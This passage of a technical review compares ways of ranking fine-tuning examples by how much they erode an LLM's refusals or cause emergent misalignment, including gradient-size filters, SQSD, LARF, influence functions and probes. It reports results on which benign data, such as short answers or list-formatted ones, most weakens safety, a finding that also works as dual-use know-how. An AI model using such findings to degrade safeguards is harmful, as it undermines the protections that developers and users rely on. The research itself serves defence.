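Random selection is the fairer baseline, because training on less data can itself reduce erosion. Compared with random selection, the median filter cut the rate by a factor of 3.0 on Qwen2.5, 2.0 on Qwen3 and 1.7 on Llama. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for the filter on Llama, but much of this variation may come from differences between the four stages rather than between seeds.

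The filter also did less for Llama's average task score, which was 46.4 with the filter and 46.8 with random selection, while Qwen3's rose from 55.0 to 58.1. But on HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, the filter reduced Llama's attack success rate from 17.2% to 5.0%. When Bach and colleagues changed the order of the last three tasks, the rate was 1.0% with the filter and 7.8% with random selection in one order, and 0.8% and 15.5% in another.

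These reruns support the filter, but they also show that other factors strongly affect the result. Reordering the tasks lowered the random-selection rate on Llama from 31.9% to 7.8%, a larger drop than the filter achieved in the original order. A competing method, O-LoRA, doesn't select examples and instead keeps the weight changes for each task perpendicular to those for earlier tasks. Its rates in the first alternative order were 6.8% on Qwen3 and 1.2% on Llama, close to the filter's 6.0% and 1.0%.

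Training on the examples with the smallest gradients did the least damage in all three models, but it lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues conclude that damage rises steadily with gradient size. That is plausible, but their conclusion combines results from two experiments. The large-gradient group comes from the single run on Dolly and the small-gradient group from the four-task sequence, so no single experiment compared all three groups.

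On Qwen3-4B, most of the filter's protection may come from discarding examples with unusual losses, which requires no per-example gradients. The attack success rate was 2.7% when the filter kept 10% of each batch, 6.0% at 20%, 5.5% at 40% and 6.6% at 60%. The loss step first cuts the batch to about 68%, so the gradient step removes few additional examples when the filter keeps 60%. Even then, the attack success rate was only a little over half that of random selection. Bach and colleagues report no run with the loss step alone.

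They compared their filter with gradient clipping, a standard technique that shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. Lowering the limit on Qwen2.5 from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, and a limit of 0.1 gave 32.4%. They infer that particular examples cause the damage, rather than gradient size itself. The test makes it unlikely that a few oversized gradients are responsible. But if clipping shrinks most gradients by a similar factor, AdamW's rescaling largely cancels the effect, so the test is weak evidence about what smaller steps would do.

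### Large gradients or short answers

The most serious problem with this evidence is that answer length differed between the groups, averaging 11.5 tokens for the largest gradients and 54.6 near the median. Classification tasks made up 28.6% of the large-gradient group, and questions about a supplied text made up 15.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that these examples stand out for their format, not their content. Choosing examples by gradient size may therefore simply select those with short answers.

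Wang and colleagues explained why short answers produce large gradients. Fine-tuning averages the loss over the tokens in an answer, and the first and last tokens tend to have a high loss. The first is hard to predict because an answer can begin in many ways. The last, which marks the end of the answer, is hard to predict when it comes early because the model gives a higher probability to continuing. If these two tokens each have a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 1, a four-token answer has an average loss of 3.5, while a hundred-token answer has an average of 1.1. In Dolly, losses for the shortest answers ranged from about 2 to 12, while those for medium and long answers were mostly between 1 and 4.

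Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that self-influence, which ranks examples much as gradient length does, mostly selects short answers, and that short answers alone can weaken a model's refusals. This is plausibly because short answers concentrate training on the first few tokens of an answer, where Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the model's behavior.

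But Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they ranked Dolly examples by answer length and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000. The group with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.8%. They also ranked the examples by their directional score without its usual correction for gradient size. The top group averaged 12 tokens per answer, almost the same as Bach and colleagues' large-gradient group, and had an attack success rate of 13.1%, compared with 41.3% for the middle group.

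Answer length therefore doesn't affect safety consistently, and its effect may depend on the model and the training settings. This makes it harder to dismiss Bach and colleagues' result as an effect of length. But they ran no length-matched control, so length could still explain the result for the models they used.

Such a control could take only the Dolly examples with answers of, say, 40 to 60 tokens, group them by gradient size, and fine-tune a model on each group. If the large-gradient group still did more damage, the score would contain information about safety beyond answer length. If the difference disappeared, developers could get the same protection by counting tokens, which takes almost no compute. The groups should also have the same mix of tasks, because classification and creative writing differ in more than length. A simpler check would compare the gradient filter with a baseline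 that trains on the examples closest to the median answer length.

### Pruning for efficiency and pruning for safety

If the link between gradient size and damage is real, the usual way of pruning with GraNd would increase the damage. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) describes how developers normally use GraNd and EL2N: they keep the highest-scoring examples, which are the ones Bach and colleagues remove. A developer who pruned Dolly to its top fifth by gradient length would end up with the most damaging training set that Bach and colleagues report. By their figures, choosing examples at random would do less damage.

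The procedure extends beyond old image classifiers. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) still presents GraNd and EL2N as foundational metrics for cutting training data. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) lists several newer selection metrics that also favor examples that are hard to learn or easy to forget. These newer metrics aren't identical to gradient length, so they may not share its effect on refusals.

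The conflict is greatest when a developer keeps only a small share of the data. Keeping the top half by gradient length would also retain some examples just above the median, which may dilute the damage. It is also unclear how much task performance a developer would lose by dropping the large-gradient examples. Bach and colleagues describe these examples as the worst choice for both task performance and safety. If that is right, there is no conflict, but they publish no task scores for models trained on that group.

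## Comparing scores on examples ranked by risk

Bach and colleagues compared examples from the top of a ranking with examples from the middle and a random sample. This comparison isn't enough for a developer who wants to filter by score, because the cut-off could fall anywhere in the ranking. The damage should therefore decrease steadily from top to bottom. A stricter ranked-subset test is to divide the ranking into several groups, train a separate model on each, and check whether any group does more damage than the one above it.

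Comparing only the highest- and lowest-scoring examples can make a poor ranking look good. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested an earlier score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 11.0% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples and 2.5% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. That is the right order, but random samples of 1,000 averaged 22.5%. The most damaging examples were probably in the middle of the ranking, so a developer who deleted the top 1,000 would have kept them.

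The stricter test is also harder to pass by luck. A score unrelated to risk would rank two groups correctly half the time, but five groups only once in 120 tries.

### Resemblance to harmful and safe examples

The earlier score comes from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They removed openly harmful content from Alpaca and Dolly and looked for the remaining examples that most weaken Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their gradient score compares each example with ten harmful requests, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal:

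anchoring score = g_z · g_harm − g_z · g_refuse

Here g_z is the example's gradient, scaled to length 1, and g_harm and g_refuse are the average gradients for the two kinds of answer. He and colleagues computed gradients on only the first ten tokens of each reply, because those usually show whether a model is refusing. They also tried a score that takes less computation. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and measures similarity to the harmful examples only.

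They fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time, with five random seeds. The top 100 Alpaca examples by the gradient score gave an average attack success rate of 66.5%, against 13.0% for random examples and 3.8% for the bottom 100. For Dolly, the top 100 gave 53.3%, but the bottom 100 gave 17.5%, more than the 8.2% for random examples. Standard deviations between runs were 5 to 17 points, so the difference between Dolly's bottom 100 and random examples may be noise.

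The ranking depended on the refusals. When He and colleagues left out the second term, the order on Dolly reversed, with 4.9% for the top 100 examples and 47.9% for the bottom 100. The hidden-state score worked well on Alpaca but ranked GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in reverse (18.3% for the top and 47.3% for the bottom).

These scores partly reflect answer format. Many of the top-ranked examples had answers written as lists, and rewriting 100 random Alpaca answers as lists raised the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 13.0% to 55.5%.

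Li and colleagues proposed their own score, LARF, which also uses hidden states but takes them from a single chosen layer. To choose the layer, they scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time. They picked the layer where scaling changed the number of refusals most. An example's score is its cosine similarity to the average of 100 harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average of 100 refusals.

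LARF separated the two ends of the ranking very well. On Llama-3.1-8B with Dolly, the HarmBench attack success rate was 85.0% for the top 1,000 examples, 51.0% for 1,000 random ones and 1.0% for the bottom 1,000, which is below the original model's 3.5%. But Li and colleagues did not test any groups ranked in between.

### SQSD step by step

Wang and colleagues did test groups in between and added a score called SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation). It compares each example's effect with the effects of whole training runs that make a model more dangerous or safer.

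They begin by producing those two models from the chat model's weights θ₀. Fine-tuning on 3,000 harmful answers, taken from a public dataset called Aegis or another called BeaverTails, gives θ_harm. Training on 10,000 comparisons between safer and less safe replies gives θ_safe. The two directions are the differences from the starting weights:

V_danger = θ_harm − θ₀

V_safety = θ_safe − θ₀

Then they work out how a single example would move the model. LoRA's trained addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two small matrices, BA. One gradient step on example z changes A by ΔA = −η∇_A and B by ΔB = −η∇_B, where ∇_A and ∇_B are the gradients of the loss on z. Multiplying out (B + ΔB)(A + ΔA) and dropping the tiny product ΔB ΔA leaves a change of

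ΔW(z) ≈ B ΔA + ΔB A = −η (B ∇_A + ∇_B A)

For each weight matrix m, they scale this change and both directions to length 1. The inner products are then cosines, and the score adds up their differences:

SQSD(z) = Σ_m [cos(ΔW_m(z), V_danger,m) − cos(ΔW_m(z), V_safety,m)]

Suppose that in the earlier model with two weights, harmful training raises the first weight and safety training lowers it. The danger direction is then (1, 0) and the safety direction is (−1, 0). A step on example B, with gradient (−1, 0), moves the weights along the danger direction, so B scores 1 − (−1) = 2. A step on example A, with gradient (0.2, 3), changes almost only the second weight, so A scores about −0.07 − 0.07 = −0.14. SQSD therefore ranks B as riskier, although A's gradient is three times as long.

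Wang and colleagues also give the score a meaning in terms of probabilities. Before any scaling, the first-order approximation gives

−η g_z · V_danger ≈ η [loss on z at θ₀ − loss on z at θ_harm]

The right-hand side is positive, and the example z is risky on this reading, when the harmful model assigns a higher probability to the reply in z than the original, safe model does.

This link is loose because a full training run separates θ_harm from θ₀. Scaling each matrix separately also breaks the equality, and Wang and colleagues compute the two cosines at different starting weights, which they choose for their sensitivity. If the link held closely, a developer could skip the gradients and compare the probabilities that the two models give to each reply. The comparison doesn't include this natural baseline.

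### Five groups, three models and two datasets

Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca by each score and took five groups of 1,000, evenly spread from the top of the ranking to the bottom. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on each group with LoRA for ten epochs. They then sent each model 550 harmful questions and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers.

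The rival scores were LARF, both of He and colleagues' scores, a reward model's score, and Guan and colleagues' version of self-influence that adjusts for reply length. The reward model is a separate network trained to rate how harmful a text is. It scores the request and reply without using any information about the model that will train on them.

These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on groups from Dolly:

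| Score | Top group | Second | Third | Fourth | Bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (BeaverTails) | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| SQSD (Aegis) | 45.3% | 28.4% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.5% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| LARF | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Self-influence, length-adjusted | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Anchoring, hidden states | 9.6% | 16.4% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 25.6% |
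| Anchoring, gradients | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |

LARF had the widest gap between top and bottom here, but only SQSD fell at every step. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, the results were as follows, with the gap in percentage points:

| Score | Combinations with a steady fall | Average gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (BeaverTails) | 5 of 6 | 55.3 | 29.8 to 75.1 |
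| SQSD (Aegis) | 5 of 6 | 44.5 | 38.4 to 62.5 |
| Reward model | 1 of 6 | 43.8 | 18.2 to 54.4 |
| LARF | 0 of 6 | 33.8 | −1.6 to 83.1 |
| Anchoring, gradients | 1 of 6 | 6.7 | −12.2 to 39.6 |
| Self-influence, length-adjusted | 0 of 6 | 6.5 | −22.9 to 38.4 |
| Anchoring, hidden states | 0 of 6 | 0.6 | −22.0 to 23.3 |

SQSD therefore passed in 10 of 12 settings, counting its two danger directions separately. One of the two failures, on Llama-2 with Alpaca, was trivial. The rate rose by three answers (from 1.5% to 2.0%) between the second and third groups, and by one answer between the last two.

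The self-influence score is the closest in this comparison to a difficulty score, and it performed badly. With Alpaca, its gap was +38.36 points on Llama-3.1-8B and −22.91 on Qwen3-8B. A developer who deleted its top-ranked examples would have removed very damaging data for Llama but some of the safest data for Qwen, and could not have told from the score which would happen.

The reward model, which reads only the text, separated the top and bottom groups about as well as SQSD did with Aegis. Some of the damage from these supposedly benign datasets may therefore come from content that an ordinary harm classifier could flag. Wang and colleagues do not describe removing such content first, as He and colleagues did using keywords. SQSD's remaining advantage is that it ordered the groups in between much better than the reward model did.

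In an ablation on Qwen3-8B with Dolly, removing the scaling to length 1, which discards gradient length, cut SQSD's gap from 68.72 points to 12.54. Both versions used the same gradients and reference directions, so including gradient length was enough to ruin the ranking. The danger direction alone kept most of the gap (64.54 points), while the safety direction alone gave 20.91. Neither produced a steady fall, although the safety direction missed by only two answers.

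### How much weight the comparison can bear

Wang and colleagues report a single rate for each group, with no repeated runs or error margins. This casts little doubt on SQSD's success, because noise is far more likely to break a steady fall than to create one. Ten passes out of twelve can't be luck, even though the settings share models and data. The exact counts are less certain, as are the failures of rivals that missed by a small amount, but most of the rivals' reversals were too large to be noise.

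The choice of starting weights is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues had a rule for picking them, but they departed from it when the resulting scores didn't rank damage consistently. They list lower-ranked choices in three of the twelve settings, and SQSD passed in all three. Had they followed the rule, SQSD might have passed in seven settings. They don't describe giving the rival scores similar second attempts. A developer would also have to fine-tune models on ranked groups to discover that the first choice had failed, which is the work a score is supposed to save.

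The result also depends on the test questions. On AdvBench, SQSD passed in nine of twelve settings. One of the failures was on Qwen3-8B with Alpaca, using the BeaverTails direction, where the third group's model answered 76.0% of the questions unsafely and the top group's 70.0%. On the main test, the same third-group model had answered only 18.7% unsafely. On the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues collected, SQSD also passed in nine settings, going by the published rates. The paper's table marks a tenth as a pass, although the rate rises from 23.1% in the third group to 26.9% in the fourth.

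Wang and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, and their versions differ from the originals. For the gradient score, He and colleagues used gradients from only the first ten tokens of a reply, but Wang and colleagues don't mention this limit. Wang and colleagues' version also subtracts similarity to two sets of refusals instead of one average. These changes might explain why the score separated the highest- and lowest-ranked Alpaca examples by 63 points on Llama-2 in He and colleagues' experiment and by −0.7 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although He and colleagues also used full fine-tuning and much smaller groups.

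LARF's results on Llama-2 may understate how well it works. Both of its negative gaps come from that model, which Li and colleagues hadn't tested. Wang and colleagues searched for LARF's sensitive layer from layer 11 upward, and for Llama-2 they chose layer 11, the lowest they searched. On the other two models, LARF's average gap was 51 points, close to SQSD's.

Still, another study also provides evidence that gradient direction carries information about harm. Reddy and colleagues studied models that developed emergent misalignment from insecure code, and measured how closely each training example's gradient matched the gradients of the harmful answers that appeared later. Insecure examples scored higher than closely matched secure ones up to 86.5% of the time.

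All these target-based scores need reference data, and their results depend on which data is used and how much. SQSD's gap on Qwen3-8B and Dolly was 26 points wider with BeaverTails than with Aegis. When He and colleagues cut their harmful references from ten to five, the attack success rate for their top 100 examples fell from 54.8% to 17.1%. SQSD also requires a developer to train a deliberately harmful model, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on harmful requests.

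### Why gradient size worked in one experiment and not the other

Wang and colleagues' results conflict most sharply with Bach and colleagues' for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Dolly, where both teams tested on AdvBench and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. In Bach and colleagues' experiment, examples with the largest gradients led to about three times the attack success rate of examples near the median. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the attack success rate was 2.9% for the group with the highest self-influence and 47.3% for the middle group.

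The simplest explanation is that these are different scores. Adjusting for reply length moves long answers up the ranking, and nobody has run the five-group test on plain gradient length. The closest score tested that way is SQSD without scaling, which combines gradient length with gradient direction. Its top group, made up of short answers, did less damage than its middle group, but that test used Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't establish what would happen on Llama.

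The training also differed. Wang and colleagues trained their models for ten passes over 1,000 examples, whereas Bach and colleagues trained theirs for three passes over 3,000. A model can probably learn a very short answer within a few passes, after which that example's gradient shrinks and the long answers cause most of the remaining changes to the weights. If so, gradient size at the starting weights would predict the damage from a short run better than from a long one.

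Size may matter when groups differ mainly in how far they move the model, and direction may matter when they all move it about equally far. A result from Guo and colleagues gives this some support. In one of their models, 100 random examples gave an attack success rate of 83.0%, and the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety still gave 54.2%, so direction accounted for only part of the damage. Neither Bach's nor Wang's team reports how far each group moved the weights, which would be an easy way to check this explanation.

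Short answers alone can't account for Bach and colleagues' result. LARF's bottom 1,000 Dolly examples averaged 18.5 tokens per answer on Llama-3.1-8B and 14.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, the two models Bach and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on them left Llama safer than before on all three of Li and colleagues' test sets and changed Qwen's rates by less than four points. Those examples also resembled refusals in the models' internal representations, so the large-gradient group may have combined short answers with another property that causes the harm. Repeating the five-group test with plain gradient length as the score, once with three passes and once with ten, would separate most of these explanations.

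### How far scoring methods agree

Different kinds of scores often pick different examples, so it matters which one a developer uses. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) split pruning methods into the information they record about each example, such as its gradient or hidden state, and the rule that uses this information to select examples. They measured how much the selected sets overlapped on two language tasks, where 1 would mean identical sets.

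Whether a method used gradients or hidden states affected which examples it selected more than its scoring rule did. A rule for finding difficult examples and one for finding examples relevant to a target task had overlaps of 0.79 and 0.86 when both used gradients. Two versions of the difficulty rule, one using gradients and the other hidden states, had overlaps of only 0.26 and 0.33. A method's stated aim is therefore a poor guide to which examples it will select. Du and colleagues also found that rules meant to pick difficult examples sometimes chose ones that the model already classified correctly and with confidence.

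*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found similar disagreement among methods that trace a model's output to its training data. It compared 12 methods on seven base models and five tasks, scoring 1,000 documents for each combination. Gradient methods had negligible rank correlation with methods that compare text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model).

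They argue that this is too strict, because a user may only need to know which of two examples matters more. So they also measured how often one method's scores predict which example in a pair another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Even two gradient methods, one adjusted for the Adam optimizer and the other for curvature, reached only 56% on general instruction data, the kind in Alpaca and Dolly.

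For filtering, these figures probably overstate how well the methods agree. Schoenegger and Roth fit a separate prediction rule for each test item, and the rule can reverse the order, so two methods that rank every example in opposite order would count as agreeing perfectly. A developer who swapped one such method for the other would delete the safest examples and keep the most harmful.

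## Removing high-scoring examples and retraining

When two scores rank the same examples differently, researchers can test which ranking is right by removing the examples each score ranks highest and retraining. This is about as close to a controlled experiment as research on training data usually gets. If two runs start from the same model with the same settings, and one lacks a thousand examples, any difference in behavior beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the missing examples.

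However, deleting the examples together shows only their combined effect. Some of them may have had no effect, or may have mattered only in combination with others.

Because training on less data can itself reduce the damage, the baseline has to be a model that lost the same number of examples at random:

benefit of the score = rate of bad behavior after random deletion − rate after deletion by score

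In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) trained a model on a mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat, and 18.72% of its answers to general questions were then misaligned. When they deleted the half of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained, the rate fell by about a third, to 12.15%. But deleting a random half lowered it to 13.94%, so using the ranking reduced the rate by only 1.8 percentage points more than random deletion did.

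### Deleting bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues ran this test on emergent misalignment, with twelve training runs per condition (four random initializations, each with three orderings of the data). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open chat model, for one pass over 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. They asked it 44 questions, on topics from ruling the world to putting out burning oil, and collected ten answers to each. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and those rated below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned.

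Their influence scores used the misaligned model's own answers as the target. Answers that were better than average for their question entered the target gradient with the opposite sign from answers that were worse. The target therefore reflected the difference between good and bad answers, not what all advice has in common. These were the results of deleting 20% of the examples, or 1,180 of them:

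| Examples deleted | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that rates text for harm. It labeled all the wrong advice unsafe, but with varying confidence, and Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by that confidence.

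The influence ranking is clearly informative, since deleting examples from one end rather than the other changed the rate by about 15 points. But it is much less useful to a developer who wants to protect a model. Deleting the 1,180 highest-influence examples lowered the rate by only five points, because the other 4,720 were also bad advice and still produced a badly misaligned model. Deleting low-influence examples had a larger effect, but it made the model worse, seemingly because those examples dilute the others.

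Fewer training steps don't explain these results. When Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant, the gap between the two ends was about the same.

They also ranked the examples by training loss and by length in three datasets of bad advice (about cars, careers and education), and found little or no predictive signal in either ranking. The training loss result bears most directly on difficulty scores because training loss, like EL2N, measures how badly the model predicts the given answer, without reference to any particular behavior. They didn't rank examples by gradient length, so GraNd is untested here. Bach and colleagues found that filtering by gradient length beat random selection, but they measured lost refusals, not emergent misalignment.

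### A few examples can be enough without being necessary

To test the middle of the ranking too, Paulo and colleagues divided the ranked career advice into ten groups of 590 examples and trained separate models on each group. Models trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and those trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate tended to fall across the whole ranking, though not at every step. The scores therefore distinguished between examples throughout the ranking, rather than only picking out a few very damaging ones.

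Smaller groups of examples could cause nearly all the misalignment. Training on a selected 5% of the data (295 examples) produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. Even a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. One pass over 1% of the data (59 examples) was too little training to have much effect. But after about a hundred passes, which matched the number of training steps in a full run, the most influential 1% caused most of the usual misalignment, while the least influential 1% caused hardly any.

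Although 59 examples were enough to misalign the model, deleting the top 1,180 left most of the misalignment in place. A ranked-subset test can identify a very damaging group but provide little evidence of what deleting it would achieve.

Paulo and colleagues looked for a property to explain why some advice does more harm. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. One of the ten most influential replies, for instance, tells someone returning to work after three years to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommends beginner Excel classes to an analyst who asked for a rigorous course in risk analysis.

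But choosing training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence did, and Paulo and colleagues say they can't convincingly explain why. Part of the reason may be that some examples are better at teaching models to give bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential 20% gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Without a clearer explanation, developers can't replace the influence score with a simple rule for choosing examples by reading them.

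### Behaviors that survived filtering

The career-advice dataset is artificial, since every example in it is bad. Rosser and Lee tried deletion on data that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished general training but not assistant training, and trained it with LoRA on 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the official dataset.

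They chose seven behaviors that were more common after this training: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. For each behavior, they ranked the documents with four kinds of method. The first was EK-FAC. The second compared how training had changed the model's activations (hidden states) on a document with how it had changed them on questions that bring out the behavior. The third used a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of the behavior in the hidden states. The fourth used an LLM judge, a language model that scores each document. They deleted the top 10% or 25% of documents, retrained the model, and compared the result with random deletion.

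For most behaviors, no method did better than random deletion. For example, deleting the 2,500 highest-ranked documents made the model no less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 50 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The probe seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and the model scored like the starting model on every other behavior.

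Refusal was the exception, since filtering with the probe or the LLM judge lowered it much more than random deletion did. Rosser and Lee then tested adding documents instead of removing them. Training only on coding problems had not made a model more likely to refuse, but refusals appeared when they added the top quarter of the documents ranked for refusal to its training data.

This result is good evidence that specific documents teach refusal. The filter deleted the documents that made the model safer, so the model refused less. For developers, this shows the risk of deleting from the wrong end of a ranking. It doesn't show that filtering protects refusal, or that a similarly small set of documents causes a model to lose refusals it has already learned.

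The experiment also used a rather weak assistant. Rosser and Lee's model gave usable answers as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official version and 14.5% for the model they started from. Some of the change in each behavior may therefore reflect a change in how often the model acted as an assistant. Any deletion that made it do so less often would lower several scores at once, which is another reason to compare with random deletion.

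### Finding bad examples and reducing damage

The methods may have failed because they can't find the right documents. To check, Rosser and Lee used the mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat, where they knew which documents were bad. It had 6,000 documents of each kind, and each method deleted 6,000, so a perfect method would have removed all the risky advice and kept all the chat.

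| Method | Risky documents deleted | Risky documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

The LLM judge found nearly all the risky documents, and the misalignment disappeared. So the methods could work, at least when the risky documents were easy to recognize and the rest of the data was harmless.

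More surprisingly, the activation method left about half as much misalignment as EK-FAC, even though it deleted 191 fewer risky documents. Each misalignment rate comes from 800 answers (100 to each of eight questions), so the six-point gap is too large to be sampling error, although another training run might give a different gap. EK-FAC removed 1,230 more risky documents than random deletion did, but its advantage in reducing misalignment is small enough to be chance.

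Rosser and Lee don't explain the reversal. Some pieces of career advice were much more damaging than others, so the activation method may have missed mostly mild documents while EK-FAC missed more damaging ones. If so, EK-FAC's poor result here is odd, because it ranked career advice by damage quite well. The choice of target might explain the difference, since Paulo and colleagues built theirs to contrast good and bad answers to the same question.

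Paulo and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting bad advice and reducing misalignment when they trained on equal parts good and bad advice. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171. Yet deleting the top 20% of examples ranked by EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment than deleting WildGuard's top 20%.

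This can happen because the deletion was too small to remove all the bad examples. Half the data was bad, so a method that deleted 20% of the data, all of it bad, would still leave 30 bad examples for every 50 good ones. Which bad examples are deleted then matters more than whether every deleted example was bad. Rosser and Lee deleted as many documents as there were risky ones, so a good enough detector could remove almost everything harmful.

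Many comparisons of attribution methods measure only detection. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for example, plants known bad examples in a dataset and grades each method on how high it ranks them. This doesn't measure how much safer a model would be if it were trained without the examples a method ranks highest, and ordinary data has no planted examples to find.

### Filtering real post-training data

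Deletion has also reduced harm in data that nobody had poisoned. Kowal and colleagues first worked with four artificial datasets, each half benign and half misaligned (slanted opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and faulty mathematics). They compared ordinary influence functions with three scores that use a direction v in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The simplest, the vector filter, needs no gradients:

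score(z) = v · a(z)

Here a(z) is the hidden state that example z produces. Concept Influence is a more elaborate method that uses influence functions to estimate each example's effect on the strength of the trait in the hidden states, rather than on the loss on particular answers.

In every setting, deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. The vector filter was about twenty times as fast (57 seconds per 1,000 examples, against 1,161) and often competitive, but it sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, where the bad examples look nothing like the evil answers they lead to. Most of these comparisons were between deleting the highest-ranked examples and deleting the lowest-ranked, which shows whether a ranking is informative but overstates what a developer would gain over random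 deletion.

The next experiment used OASST1, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

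This result is encouraging, although the harm was small to begin with. Kowal and colleagues also found that evil scores generally rose with the amount of training data, so a random 5% would probably also have scored below 2.3. The benefit of the ranking is the difference from that random 5%, not the full 1.5 points.

The best evidence for filtering comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri. They studied a loss of safety that arose during ordinary development of OLMo 2 7B. Its developers first trained the model to imitate good replies, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. After the first stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the original request,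 but it complied 95% of the time when the request included "no more than 50 words".

Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that caused this change. For each prompt, they subtracted the hidden state for the earlier model's refusal from that for the later model's harmful answer, then averaged the results into one direction. They ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected replies matched that direction. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected reply refused, while the five lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse.

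Deleting the 30,000 pairs that the probe scored highest, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63% on 120 test prompts from real users. Random deletion, an LLM judge and a gradient-based influence score all produced smaller reductions. For the smallest deletion tested, however, the judge and the gradient score did better than the probe. The model didn't get noticeably worse at mathematics or instruction following, but it refused harmless requests slightly more often.

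Twenty language models had written the replies. Xiao and Aranguri deleted every pair that involved any of four of these models, which cut harmful answers by 84%. This suggests that the source of an example can be as useful as its score. However, they used the scores to choose the four models, and different scores led to different sets.

The problem has also appeared outside OLMo 2. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on two public preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. However, these results come from data in which some accepted replies were unsafe, so they don't show that the same method would find anything useful in Alpaca or Dolly once the openly harmful examples are removed.

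### Taught by a few examples or elicited by many

Rosser and Lee suggest that how well filtering works depends on where a behavior comes from. Training may teach the model a new behavior through examples that show it. Or training may elicit a behavior the model already had by making it act more like an assistant, in which case almost any assistant data can elicit it.

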